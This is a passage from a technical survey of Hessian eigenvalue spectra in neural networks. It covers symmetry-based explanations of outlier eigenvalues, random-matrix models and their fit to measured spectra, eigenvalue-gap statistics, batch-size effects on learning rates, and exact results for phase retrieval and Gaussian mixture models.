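Arjevani also uses symmetry to explain the outliers. Suppose a rotation or reflection R of weight space leaves the Hessian unchanged, so that RᵀHR = H. If v is an eigenvector of H, then Rv is one too, with the same eigenvalue. Unless Rv is a multiple of v, that eigenvalue occurs at least twice. A large set of such operations makes whole groups of eigenvalues equal, and a small change that breaks the symmetry spreads each group into a cluster. Arjevani finds a symmetric setting close to the real one and follows the groups as they spread.

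The simplest case is the two-cluster problem on which Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found two isolated eigenvalues. The smallest network that Arjevani analyses has two hidden layers of two ReLUs and 18 weights. Requiring the two output biases to be equal leaves 17 weights. At the minima that Adam reached, the Hessian then has a group of 16 symmetries, which make its six non-zero eigenvalues come in three pairs. One symmetry swaps the columns of any change to the first layer's weight matrix. It exists because swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged and because the first layer treats both coordinates alike at these minima. Relabelling or rescaling the hidden units cannot explain the pairs, because these operations change the weights at a typical minimum.

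Letting the two biases differ again adds one row and one column to the Hessian. The eigenvalues of the larger symmetric matrix alternate with those of the smaller one, so an eigenvalue that occurs twice in the smaller matrix occurs at least once in the larger. One member of each pair therefore stays in place, while the other can only move up, at most as far as the next pair. Two of the three pairs split, and the largest pair becomes the two isolated eigenvalues.

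For K clusters, Arjevani moves the random centres to the nearest orthogonal arrangement. With 15 clusters in 15 dimensions and a network of 1,800 weights without biases, the Hessian at the symmetric minimum has 960 zero eigenvalues. Only 2K − 1 of the others, here 29, stay away from zero as K grows, and the rest shrink like 1/K. When the centres return to their random positions, a group of K − 1 equal eigenvalues spreads into K − 1 outliers, which explains why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

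The evidence on real images is less direct. In a network trained on MNIST, the eigenvalues form narrow bands only when Arjevani changes the inner product that defines lengths and angles in weight space. With the ordinary inner product, they form broader clusters.

### A near-zero bulk before training

Symmetry also constrains the spectrum at random initialisation, where no minimum or symmetric data set is needed. Hidden units are interchangeable at that stage, so the Hessian averaged over all random draws of the weights does not change when the units in a layer swap places. Arjevani studied a classifier with d inputs, two hidden layers of m ReLUs, two classes and the cross-entropy loss. There, the symmetry forces the averaged Hessian to have the same curvature in (m − 1)² directions among the weights between the hidden layers. This curvature is at most

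(M/(2dm)) (1 − 1/π)

where M is the mean squared length of the inputs, so it shrinks as 1/m.

Between weights of the same layer, S adds no curvature unless a unit switches on or off, and the curvature from G is never negative. The small average therefore can't come from large positive and negative curvatures cancelling. Non-negative numbers with a small average must be mostly small, which is how Arjevani gets a bound for a single random draw.

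For the two clusters in the plane and m = 1,000, the network has 1,006,002 weights. The bound then implies, with probability at least 90 per cent, that at least 91 per cent of the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 0.1. At most 7,000 eigenvalues, or 0.7 per cent, can be negative, whereas half are negative at a typical random point of the spin glass.

This bound applies to the Hessian that software computes by differentiating the loss twice on each example, which leaves out the effect of the ReLU kinks on the average loss. For example, the average of max(0, x − w) over a standard Gaussian x has a second derivative of 0.40 with respect to w at w = 0, but differentiating example by example gives zero. Measured spectra of ReLU networks can therefore differ from the curvature of the loss over the whole data distribution.

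### Objections to random matrices, and some answers

Arjevani argues that random-matrix models cannot be the basic explanation, partly because the pattern already appears in networks with 18 weights. The semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws describe large matrices, so the objection does rule out deriving the shape of the bulk from them in a network this small.

This objection is weaker against the signal-and-noise explanation. Whatever the matrix's dimensions, adding noise moves each eigenvalue by at most the noise's largest absolute eigenvalue, so a signal more than twice that bound leaves a gap even in an 18 × 18 matrix. Only the sharp BBP threshold requires a large matrix. In an n × n matrix, the transition is spread over a range of signal strengths θ of order n^(−1/3), or about 0.4 for n = 18.

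At small sizes, exact algebra can still describe the spectrum better than a random-matrix limit. In *Closed Form of the Hessian Spectrum for Some Neural Networks*, Singh and Hofmann (2024) used exact algebra to derive every eigenvalue for linear and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width and one-dimensional data. They found that the outliers come in pairs.

A stronger objection is that the near-zero bulk persists even when the examples far outnumber the weights. The rank bound guarantees zeros in G only when there are more weights than examples times outputs, so it does not explain the bulk in this case. The bulk also contradicts the Wishart model of G, in which all the eigenvalues lie close to a common positive value when data are plentiful.

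A defender of random matrix theory can reply that the fault lies in assuming independent entries. Pennington and Worah also used the theory but kept the network's structure, and they found that half of the eigenvalues of a linear network's G are zero when data is unlimited. Arjevani's own result at initialisation also concerns a random matrix, whose symmetries come from the architecture.

Arjevani's other objection is that random-matrix models do not explain what organises the spectrum at a particular critical point. Fort and Ganguli's work partly answers this, because they measured the clustering that their model assumes. But the model does not derive the clustering, and it sets the number of outliers from the number of scores.

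### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations make different predictions about the number of large eigenvalues:

| Explanation | Ten balanced classes | One output, d inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered gradients | 9 | 1 |
| Class means | 10, plus a group of 80 | not applicable |
| Depth of a linear network | 100, for a target of rank 10 | 1 |
| Symmetry (Gaussian data) | 19 | of order d |

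In a linear classifier with ten classes, each of the 100 large eigenvalues corresponds to an input direction that separates the classes, paired with an output direction. Under squared error and with equal singular values, all 100 are equal. Papyan's averages have the same 10 × 10 structure, with one for each pair of image class and label, but in his networks, which use cross-entropy, ten eigenvalues are far larger than the others.

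Regression with one output separates the explanations more clearly. Arjevani trained small networks to reproduce the sum of d ReLUs, one for each input coordinate, and the number of outlier eigenvalues grew in proportion to d. The number of classes or outputs cannot explain this growth. A signal-plus-noise model could accommodate d signals, but Fort and Ganguli's version does not predict them.

Adding layers would test Deng and colleagues' explanation. On whitened data, the ratio between the two groups of eigenvalues should double when the depth doubles. The formula for uneven inputs implies that depth has a smaller effect on raw images. Fort and Ganguli's explanation, based on clusters, and Papyan's, based on class means, do not imply a ratio that grows with depth.

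Varying the amount of data can show why so many eigenvalues are near zero. If the zeros came only from a shortage of examples, they would disappear once the number of examples times the number of outputs exceeded the number of weights. Zeros caused by weight changes that leave the function unchanged should remain, as they did in the small networks that Arjevani studied. The test is harder to run in a network with millions of weights, because Lanczos quadrature cannot distinguish an exact zero from a small eigenvalue and S spreads out the zeros of G.

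## Which random-matrix predictions survive in real Hessians?

Random-matrix theory makes predictions on two scales. Global predictions describe the whole spectrum, such as where the bulk ends and what share of the eigenvalues is negative. Local predictions describe the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, after correcting for the local density of eigenvalues. In nuclear physics, the local predictions succeeded and the global ones failed. Tests on neural networks have so far given similar results, although the local evidence is weaker than it looks.

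### The shape of the spectrum

Granziol ran the main test of the spectrum's overall shape in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*. He trained VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 15.3 million weights, and PreResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At the end of training, neither Hessian had a semicircular spectrum. Both had a sharp peak at zero, a lopsided bulk and outliers, some of them negative.

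He also compared the G and S of VGG-16 with the laws Pennington and Bahri assigned to them. With 50,000 training images and 100 classes, the capacity ratio φ is about 3.1. The Marchenko–Pastur law then predicts that two thirds of G's eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest lie between 0.56 and 7.6 times the average, leaving a gap above zero. The measured G had no gap. Most of its eigenvalues were close to zero, with the density falling rapidly from there. Choosing a smaller scale for the law would close the gap only by shrinking the whole distribution to zero. S also had a sharp peak and a steep decline, and it had outliers, though smaller ones than G. Papyan had found no outliers in the S of VGG11 on MNIST.

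The size of the network can't explain the mismatch, because for matrices that obey these laws the deviation shrinks at least as fast as P^(−1/4), which is about 2 per cent for P = 10 million weights.

### Consequences for the spin-glass claims

Choromanska and colleagues' claim that critical points above the threshold energy are high-index saddles depends on the stiffness of the semicircle. Granziol objected that the proof of this stiffness uses the exact Gaussian form of the entries and does not cover outliers, which real Hessians have. He concluded that outliers invalidate the claim entirely.

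Adding a matrix of rank r changes the number of negative eigenvalues by at most r, so ten outliers cannot turn a saddle with thousands of downward directions into a minimum. Outliers do blur the layers of critical points below the energy threshold, because neighbouring layers differ by a single downward direction.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) partly answer the objection about Gaussian entries in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, which extends a theorem of Ben Arous, Bourgade and McKenna on random determinants. They showed that saddles whose index is small relative to the dimension N are, on average and on the exponential scale, no more numerous than minima. Their result does not require Gaussian entries, only that the probability of a noticeable deviation from the limiting density shrinks faster than exp(−cN ln N) for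 every c. They did not prove that the Hessian of a network meets this condition.

The mismatch in the bulk is more serious, because the threshold energy and the 3/2 law both require a spectrum whose edge moves through zero as the loss falls. The measured spectra are densest at zero, so they have no such edge.

The Hessian spectrum alone cannot determine how many critical points a loss surface has. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues took the peak of eigenvalues near zero as a sign that large networks have simple loss surfaces with few critical points. Their argument used the Kac–Rice formula, in which the average of |det H| grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, at a rate equal to the average of ln|λ| over the spectrum. Many eigenvalues near zero make this rate negative, but its sign depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 adds ln 1,000 to the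 rate and leaves every critical point where it was. The formula also contains the density of the gradient, which cancels this change.

### Products and sparse matrices

Granziol looked for random matrices whose spectra peak at zero. One candidate is the product of L independent Gaussian matrices, much as a network multiplies the weights of successive layers. He took its eigenvalue density to be proportional to |λ|^(−2+2/L) up to a cut-off, and reported excellent agreement with S for VGG-16.

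The formula does not fit a Hessian, however. It gives the density of eigenvalues over the complex plane, because a product of independent Gaussian matrices is not symmetric and has complex eigenvalues. On the real line, the area under the curve near zero is infinite whenever L is 2 or more, so no symmetric matrix can have this density. The curve also never falls faster than |λ|^(−2), but Papyan's two fits to the S of VGG11 did, with exponents of −2.2 and −2.7.

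The product model of G is sounder. It multiplies the product matrix by its transpose, which gives a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. With L square factors, its density rises near zero as λ^(−L/(L+1)). (Granziol's printed exponent, −(1+1/s), would again give an infinite area and is probably a sign error.) Factors of unequal size add eigenvalues that are exactly zero, because a product that passes through a layer half as wide has at most half the rank. With five square factors, the largest eigenvalue is about 15 times the mean, so this model has a peak at zero but no outliers.

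The other candidate is a percolated matrix, a Wigner matrix in which each entry is kept with probability k/P and otherwise set to zero. Each row therefore has about k non-zero entries, however large the matrix is. A fraction of about e^(−k) of the rows are all zeros, and each of these rows gives an eigenvalue of zero. The spectrum has a peak at zero and tails that extend past the edge of the semicircle.

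Measured Hessians are not sparse in this sense. Granziol sampled rows from the Hessian of VGG-16 and found that only about 8 per cent of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, the precision of the hardware, although 84 per cent were below 10⁻⁶. A percolated matrix with k = 10 would have about ten non-zero entries in a row of 15.3 million. He concluded that sparsity matters but cannot by itself determine the spectrum.

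| Model | Numbers to choose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | scale | peak at zero, outliers |
| Marchenko–Pastur | scale (φ follows from the counts) | small non-zero eigenvalues, outliers |
| Product of L matrices | scale, L, a width ratio for each inner layer | outliers |
| Percolated | scale, k | the many small but non-zero entries |
| Percolated product | all of the above | the same entries |

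A better match is less impressive when the model has more numbers to adjust. Granziol judged the match from plots and gave no rule for deriving L or k from the architecture. For example, he simulated five factors for G, while VGG-16 has 16 layers of weights. He pointed out that a peak at zero would help explain why simple curves of low loss can connect different solutions. But a curve needs only one flat direction at each point, so these curves are weak evidence for millions of flat directions.

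### A law derived from the network

A random-matrix law can describe the whole spectrum exactly if it is derived from the network's own formula. Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* lists one such study, *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025), among the random-matrix work whose scope it considers limited. In that study, a "student" network learns the outputs of a "teacher", a fixed network of the same shape with random weights. Couto and colleagues calculated the Hessian where the student's weights equal the teacher's. The loss there is zero, so S vanishes and H equals G.

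Couto and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer, one output, no biases and unlimited Gaussian inputs. If the activation function is linear, the eigenvalues from the two layers add up, as in Pennington and Worah's linear network. With a single output, W₂ contributes only its squared length, which follows a scaled chi-square distribution. The eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ still follow a Marchenko–Pastur law, so the paper describes the spectrum as a convolution of the two distributions. This convolution describes an average over many teachers. For a single teacher, W₂ has a fixed length, so it only shifts the Marchenko–Pastur law, by an amount close to 1 in a large network.

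For nonlinear activation functions they computed the spectra numerically. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, their results give:

| Activation | Weights | Non-zero eigenvalues | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,100 | 100 | from about 1 to 5 |
| x + εx² | 10,100 | 5,150 | bulk near zero, and one eigenvalue that grows with the network |
| Error function | 10,100 | 10,100 | bulk near zero, and 100 larger eigenvalues |

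In the first two cases, the number of non-zero eigenvalues equals the number of coefficients needed to write down the function the network computes. With the error function, an S-shaped curve, the network's function cannot be reduced to fewer coefficients, and Couto and colleagues found no eigenvalues that were exactly zero. The bulk of the spectrum still moves closer to zero as the network grows. There are 100 larger eigenvalues, the same as the number of output weights, which fits Arjevani's finding that regression with a single output can have many outliers.

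The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian sets how fast the loss falls late in training. Couto and colleagues started a linear student near its teacher's weights and found that the loss eventually fell as exp(−2λt), where λ is that eigenvalue and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. They could prove this law only for the linear case, which lacks the bulk of small non-zero eigenvalues that real networks have.

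### Gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues

Eigenvalues lie closer together where the density is high, so testing local predictions requires a correction called unfolding. Let I(λ) be the expected number of eigenvalues below λ. Unfolding replaces each eigenvalue λᵢ with I(λᵢ), and the gaps sᵢ = I(λᵢ) − I(λᵢ₋₁) then average 1 across the spectrum.

For GOE matrices, the distribution of these gaps is very close to the Wigner surmise:

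p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

The Wigner surmise for the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues can be derived from a 2 × 2 matrix. With diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the gap is √((a − c)² + 4b²). In the GOE, a − c and 2b are independent Gaussians of equal variance, and the gap is small only if both are small. This makes p(s), the density of the gap divided by its mean, proportional to s near zero. Independent eigenvalues would instead follow the Poisson law, p(s) = exp(−s). The probability that s is below 0.1 is 0.8 per cent under the surmise and 9.5 per cent under the Poisson law.

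Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, tested the surmise on networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue:

- Logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, and networks with two or three hidden layers, all on MNIST. They have between 7,850 and 20,060 weights.
- Logistic regression on the features that a pretrained 34-layer residual network extracts from CIFAR-10 images, with 5,130 weights.
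- A convolutional network on CIFAR-10, cut to about a third of its usual size, which reached 69 per cent accuracy.
- A network with three hidden layers that predicts bicycle rentals from 13 variables.

They computed a separate Hessian for each batch of 64 examples. For the largest MNIST network, that gave 157 spectra from the test images. A random two thirds of the spectra served to estimate I(λ), and they unfolded the remaining third. They also used a statistic that needs no unfolding, the ratio r of two consecutive gaps, for which the GOE prediction is

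P(r) = 27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2))

The eigenvalue density hardly changes across three neighbouring eigenvalues, so it cancels in the ratio of their two spacings. This made it possible to test the Hessian of a whole data set as well as those of batches. The spacing histograms followed the GOE curves closely, although none of the densities was a semicircle. Neither training the network nor switching between training and test data visibly changed the results.

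### How much the agreement proves

Some of the agreement probably comes from rounding errors. In logistic regression the scores are linear in the weights, so S is zero and H equals G. A batch of 64 examples with ten classes gives G a rank of at most 64 × 9 = 576, so in the model with 5,130 weights at least 88 per cent of the eigenvalues are zero in exact arithmetic. The computer returns tiny random values for them, and random errors in a symmetric matrix should themselves produce GOE gaps. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating discarded eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰, which removed between 29 and 40 per cent of all eigenvalues in the largest MNIST network. But rounding errors are usually far larger than 10⁻²⁰, and the model with 5,130 weights matched the surmise without any cut-off.

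Their test of G on the bicycle data has the same weakness. With one output and 64 examples, G has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, but the network has about 16,600 weights. The gap ratios computed over whole data sets are better evidence. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, G can have rank up to 90,000, more than any of these networks has weights, so the rank bound no longer forces eigenvalues to be zero.

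We would learn little about the loss even from clean agreement, because the 2 × 2 argument applies to any two eigenvalues that come close together in a symmetric matrix without special structure, whatever the matrix describes. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating demonstrated this with random Gaussian functions in 300 dimensions. They varied the correlations and added zeros or outliers, which produced very different eigenvalue densities, but the gap ratios remained indistinguishable from the GOE's.

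The surmise would fail for a Hessian with certain kinds of exact structure. If the Hessian split into two independent halves of equal density, small gaps would be half as common as under the Poisson law, instead of nearly absent as the surmise predicts. Symmetries that force eigenvalues to coincide would produce gaps of exactly zero. A match is therefore evidence against both kinds of structure in most of the spectrum, but it is not evidence about the outliers, which are too few to affect a histogram of thousands of gaps.

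The three authors also proposed, by analogy with quantum physics, that GOE gaps mean that training has no simpler description. Chaotic quantum systems have GOE gaps, while those with simple, solvable motion have Poisson gaps. Their logistic regression result is evidence against this proposal, because the gaps followed the GOE even though the loss is convex and training is about as simple as it gets.

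### Outliers in mini-batches

Universal properties are still useful, because they allow calculations that don't assume a semicircle. The 2022 model of Baskerville and colleagues writes the Hessian on a batch of b examples as

H_batch = A + s(b)X

where A is the Hessian over all the data, X is the noise from sampling and s(b) shrinks as the batch grows. A has a few outliers and is otherwise nearly zero. The spectrum of X can have any shape. The essential assumption is that the eigenvectors of X point in no preferred direction, a property called quantum unique ergodicity. They showed that this property, together with independence and a condition on how tightly the spectrum of X concentrates, is enough for the rule of adding R-transforms to hold. The result does not cover the Wishart-plus-Wigner model, because G and S are not independent.

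An outlier θ of A then appears in the batch Hessian at about θ + R(1/θ), where R is the R-transform of the scaled noise. This follows from the condition g(λ) = 1/θ for an outlier of a signal plus noise. For large outliers and s(b) = b^(−υ), it becomes

λ ≈ θ + m/b^υ + (k/b^(2υ)) (1/θ + c/θ²)

where m and k are the mean and variance of the noise eigenvalues, and c corrects for the part of A that is not exactly low-rank.

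Baskerville and colleagues ran their tests on VGG-16 and a wide 28-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, and on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. At intervals during training, they estimated the five largest eigenvalues for a range of batch sizes, using ten batches per size. Each fit had nine adjustable numbers: five values of θ, the constants m, k and c, and the exponent υ.

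| Network | Before training | During training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | excellent | reasonable | good |
| VGG-16 | excellent | reasonable until about epoch 225 | fails |
| Small network on MNIST | excellent | poor from epoch 1 | poor |

They took the successes as indirect evidence that networks too large to test directly have universal statistics, and conjectured that residual networks fit best because their loss surfaces are smoother. However, the fitted constants point to a problem with the model. The fitted mean m started near zero and grew during training. In a network without batch normalisation, such as their VGG-16, the batch Hessian is an average over examples, so the noise has mean zero by definition and m should stay at zero. Averaging independent examples should also make υ equal to ½, but the best exponent generally differed from ½ and changed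 during training. This is probably because the noise changes shape with the batch size. The G of a small batch has very low rank, and rescaling cannot turn its spectrum into that of a large batch.

### Batch size and the learning rate

In the simplest case, where the noise is semicircular and A has low rank, the outlier lies at θ + σ²/(bθ), where σ² is the variance of the noise eigenvalues for a single example. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts used this case in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) to connect the spectrum with the choice of learning rate.

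The formula implies a rule if the batch Hessian's largest eigenvalue λ limits the learning rate to 2/λ. Suppose the full Hessian has an outlier of 20 and σ is 100:

| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Learning-rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (edge of the noise) | 0.010 |
| 4 | 100 (edge of the noise) | 0.020 |
| 25 | 40 (outlier about to emerge) | 0.050 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.080 |
| 400 | 21.3 | 0.094 |
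| very large | 20 | 0.100 |

Up to a batch size of σ²/θ², here 25, the noise hides the outlier and the limit rises as the square root of the batch size. Beyond that, larger batches can at most double the limit. The square-root scaling follows from the semicircle shape of the noise spectrum. If the noise instead resembles a Wishart matrix with far more weights than examples, its upper edge falls as 1/b and the limit rises in proportion to the batch size. The rule therefore depends on the global shape of the noise spectrum, which the local laws do not determine, and the exponents fitted in the batch experiments were not consistently ½.

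### Why damping might simplify training

Some optimisers multiply the gradient by (Ĥ + δ)⁻¹, where Ĥ is an estimate of the curvature from the current batch and δ is a small positive damping constant. The step is hard to analyse because Ĥ and the gradient are both random and depend on each other. Baskerville and colleagues argue that the randomness of Ĥ hardly matters in a large network. They use a local law, a theorem that holds for many random matrices, under which the entries of (Ĥ + δ)⁻¹ are close to those of a fixed matrix Π. For unit vectors u and v, uᵀ(Ĥ + δ)⁻¹v differs from uᵀΠv by at most order 1/(Nδ), where N is the number of weights.

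Replacing the random matrix with Π is then safe if the damping δ is much larger than the step size times the gradient's length, divided by the number of weights N. With 15 million weights, a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, that threshold is about 7 × 10⁻⁹. The only noise left in the step is gradient noise, which enters linearly. In this account damping prevents division by zero and also controls the replacement error, whose bound grows without limit as δ goes to zero.

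The local law holds for directions chosen independently of Ĥ, but the optimiser applies (Ĥ + δ)⁻¹ to a gradient computed from the same batch as Ĥ. That gradient can be far from a generic direction, as Ghorbani and colleagues found in networks without batch normalisation. Baskerville and colleagues do not test this experimentally, and they consider proving a local law for the Hessian of any deep network well out of reach.

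## How far can exact theory follow the spectrum through training?

The formulas for very wide networks describe the Hessian throughout training only because such networks learn no features. Outside that regime, mathematicians have derived exact spectra for simple models in the proportional limit, where the number of examples N and the input dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio δ = N/d. These results assume Gaussian inputs and a single trained layer, but not that G and S are independent.

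### One coefficient per example

Suppose the loss on example i depends on the weights w only through the dot product h = w·xᵢ. Its second derivatives then form the matrix aᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to h, and the Hessian is

H = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

In phase retrieval with output h² and loss ¼(y − h²)², for example, G contributes 2h² to the coefficient and S contributes h² − y, so a = 3h² − y. G and S are strongly dependent because they are weighted sums of the same matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. This causes no difficulty, since one can add the coefficients first and apply random matrix theory once, to the sum.

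There is another dependence to deal with, since aᵢ is a function of the input that it multiplies. But it depends on xᵢ only through two dot products, one with w and one with the hidden vector that determines y. In the other d − 2 directions, a Gaussian input is independent of aᵢ. Those directions determine the bulk, which is therefore the same as if all the coefficients were independent of the inputs. The R-transforms of the N terms add up as they did for the Wishart model of G, which gives

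z = 1/g + ⟨a/(1 − ag/δ)⟩

Here g is the Stieltjes transform of the spectrum at z, and the angle brackets denote the average over examples. If every a is 1, the solution is the Marchenko–Pastur law with c = 1/δ. For other coefficients, it is called a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law.

The few remaining directions can produce outliers. If a depends on the input only through its component along one unit vector e, an outlier λ satisfies

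λ = ⟨a(e·x)²/(1 − ag(λ)/δ)⟩

With unlimited data, the right-hand side becomes ⟨a(e·x)²⟩, the average curvature along e. An outlier therefore requires the coefficient a to be unusually large or small on examples with large (e·x)². With several special directions, the equation becomes a condition on the determinant of a small matrix.

### When the bulk departs from Marchenko–Pastur

Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, proved formulas of this kind for a broad family of models with one layer of weights. The inputs can have any mean and covariance, but the weights must be independent of the data. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, the bulk depends on how much the coefficient varies between examples:

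| Model | Coefficient a | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, squared error | 1 | exactly Marchenko–Pastur |
| Logistic loss | p(1 − p), at most ¼ | close to Marchenko–Pastur |
| Exponential loss, exp(−yh) | exp(−yh), no upper limit | long upper tail without an edge |
| Phase retrieval | 3h² − y, either sign | no edge, partly negative |

In simulations with 800 dimensions and 6,000 examples, the logistic spectrum looked like a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law because p(1 − p) varied little. The resemblance disappeared when the loss or the input covariance changed. When half of the input directions had variance 1 and the other half variance 4, the bulk split in two, but it did not split with variances 1 and 2. A spectrum with several bulks therefore does not prove that the data has class structure.

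A bulk without an edge cannot have outliers in the limit. One eigenvalue appeared isolated in the phase retrieval simulation, but Liao and Mahoney attribute this to the matrix's finite size and expect the eigenvalue to join the bulk in larger matrices.

When the coefficient is bounded, they find two sources of outliers. One is a non-zero input mean μ. For the logistic loss at w = 0, every coefficient is ¼, and an outlier appears above the bulk once |μ|² exceeds 1/√δ. With four examples per dimension (δ = 4), this threshold is 0.5. At |μ|² = 0.8, the outlier is at 0.59, just above the bulk's edge at 0.56, and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and μ is 0.46.

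The other source of outliers is the weight vector w. Under the logistic loss, examples with a large component along w get confident predictions and so have small coefficients in the Hessian. This lowers the curvature along w and puts the outlier below the bulk. As w grows, the outlier separates from the bulk and later merges with it again, but its eigenvector aligns more and more closely with w. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much information an eigenvector holds.

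### Stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples

A network's weights are independent of the data only before training. In *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) tracked the spectrum during stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Their main case is multiclass logistic regression on inputs from k Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has variance 1/λ in every direction, so λ measures signal strength. S is zero, as in any logistic regression.

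They proved that the bulk and the outliers of each class's diagonal block depend on the weights only through the inner products among the classifier's weight vectors and the cluster means. With ten classes and ten clusters, there are 210 of these inner products, however many weights the model has. In the limit of large d, the inner products follow a closed system of differential equations during training. Solving that system and substituting the solution into the spectral formulas gives the spectrum at any time.

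If training starts from zero weights and the cluster means are at right angles with length 1, the initial bulk follows a Marchenko–Pastur law. Outliers appear when λ exceeds k/√δ, where k is the number of clusters and δ is the number of examples per dimension. For three clusters and four examples per dimension, this threshold is 1.5. At λ = 3, the formulas give a bulk edge of 0.167 and three equal outliers at 0.185. Small random initial weights change the threshold and can add outliers whose eigenvectors point along the random weights and contain no information about the clusters.

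In the first steps from zero weights, the bulk does not change to first order, but the group of equal outliers splits. One grows, and its eigenvector turns towards the mean of the block's own class, while the other k − 1 shrink. If λ is slightly below the threshold, the spectrum starts without outliers and one emerges during training, which is the BBP transition with training time in place of signal strength.

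The theorems describe a Hessian computed on fresh examples. In simulations with 20,000 dimensions, the Hessian computed on the training examples looked much the same, but the proof does not cover it because the weights depend on those examples.

### Easy and hard directions

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) overcomes this obstacle for full-batch gradient descent, which uses the same examples at every step. The network has one hidden layer of m units, and only the weights into that layer are trained. The label depends on the input only through its components along k hidden directions, and m and k stay fixed while N and d grow.

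A hidden direction is hard if the input's component z along it averages to zero for any given label and any given values of the other hidden components. In phase retrieval, y = z², so the direction is hard because z and −z are equally likely for every label. If the label is a generic symmetric function of two components z₁ and z₂, the direction of their sum is easy, because the label depends on whether the sum is positive or negative. The direction of their difference is hard, because swapping the components reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the label unchanged.

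Earlier work had shown that gradient descent can learn easy directions within a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang proved that, in the limit of large d, the weights remain orthogonal to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps. The gradient contains no usable information about these directions, so a network that learns them must rely on curvature.

### The bulk and the negative outlier

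Gradient descent uses the data matrix X only by multiplying it with the current weights and with vectors computed from the errors. A fixed number of steps therefore depends on X along only a fixed number of directions. If X is Gaussian, the rest of it is as random as before, given those products. The Hessian is then a matrix with fresh random inputs plus a correction whose rank depends on m, k and the number of steps, but not on d. This correction can't change the bulk, which remains a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law. Only the distribution of the coefficients changes from step to step, and a set of equations whose size does not grow with d determines it.

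For a single hidden unit with activation function σ, G and S again combine into one coefficient,

a = ℓ″σ′² + ℓ′σ″

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. With many units and a convex loss, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, multiplied by m, equals that of S to within an error of order 1/m. S again splits into one block per hidden unit, and each block is a weighted sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ.

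Montanari and Wang proved that each training step has a threshold number of examples per dimension. Above this threshold, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue below the bulk of its spectrum, and the corresponding eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. With fewer examples, no eigenvector at the lower end of the spectrum overlaps with them in the limit.

### Phase retrieval, in numbers

For phase retrieval with a single hidden unit, Montanari and Wang used the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The formulas give a predicted threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one around that value.

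The best algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, and below that no method can do better than guessing. It computes an eigenvector of Σ T(yᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ for a well-chosen function T of the label. Gradient descent in effect does the same with the Hessian, but its coefficients depend on the activation function, the loss and the learning rate, and are not tuned to find the hidden vector. Training started from the best algorithm's estimate succeeded with about a fifth of the data required from a random start.

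The threshold rises during training, so the Hessian is more informative at the start than later. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) had already found this in *From Zero to Hero*, using methods from statistical physics. Their loss was the squared difference between h² and y, divided by 1 + y to limit the effect of extreme labels, and they kept the weights on a sphere.

| Model | Threshold at the start | Threshold late in training |
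|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Wang, GeLU | 4.35 | about 6.0 |
| Montanari and Wang, bounded activation, quadratic near zero | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | 1.13 | 6.55 |

Bonnaire and colleagues estimated their late threshold from simulated samples of the states in which gradient descent gets stuck. An approximate calculation with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered systems, gave a value of 6.9 for this threshold. Montanari and Wang consider the physics picture correct but note that this kind of analysis is not exact in general.

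Between the two thresholds, the Hessian at a random start has a downward direction that points towards the hidden vector. As the loss falls, this direction turns away from the hidden vector and its outlying eigenvalue merges into the bulk. In an infinite system, this happens before the weights can move far along it, because their initial overlap with the hidden vector is only about 1/√d.

Finite systems can escape in time. The overlap has to grow about 32-fold with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000-fold with a million, but the growth is exponential, so the second takes only twice as long. Bonnaire and colleagues show a run with 2,048 dimensions that succeeded at δ = 3.1, less than half the limiting threshold. When they held the overlap at zero for the first 60,000 steps, success began only near δ = 5.5. When they started along the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, it began near δ = 2.1.

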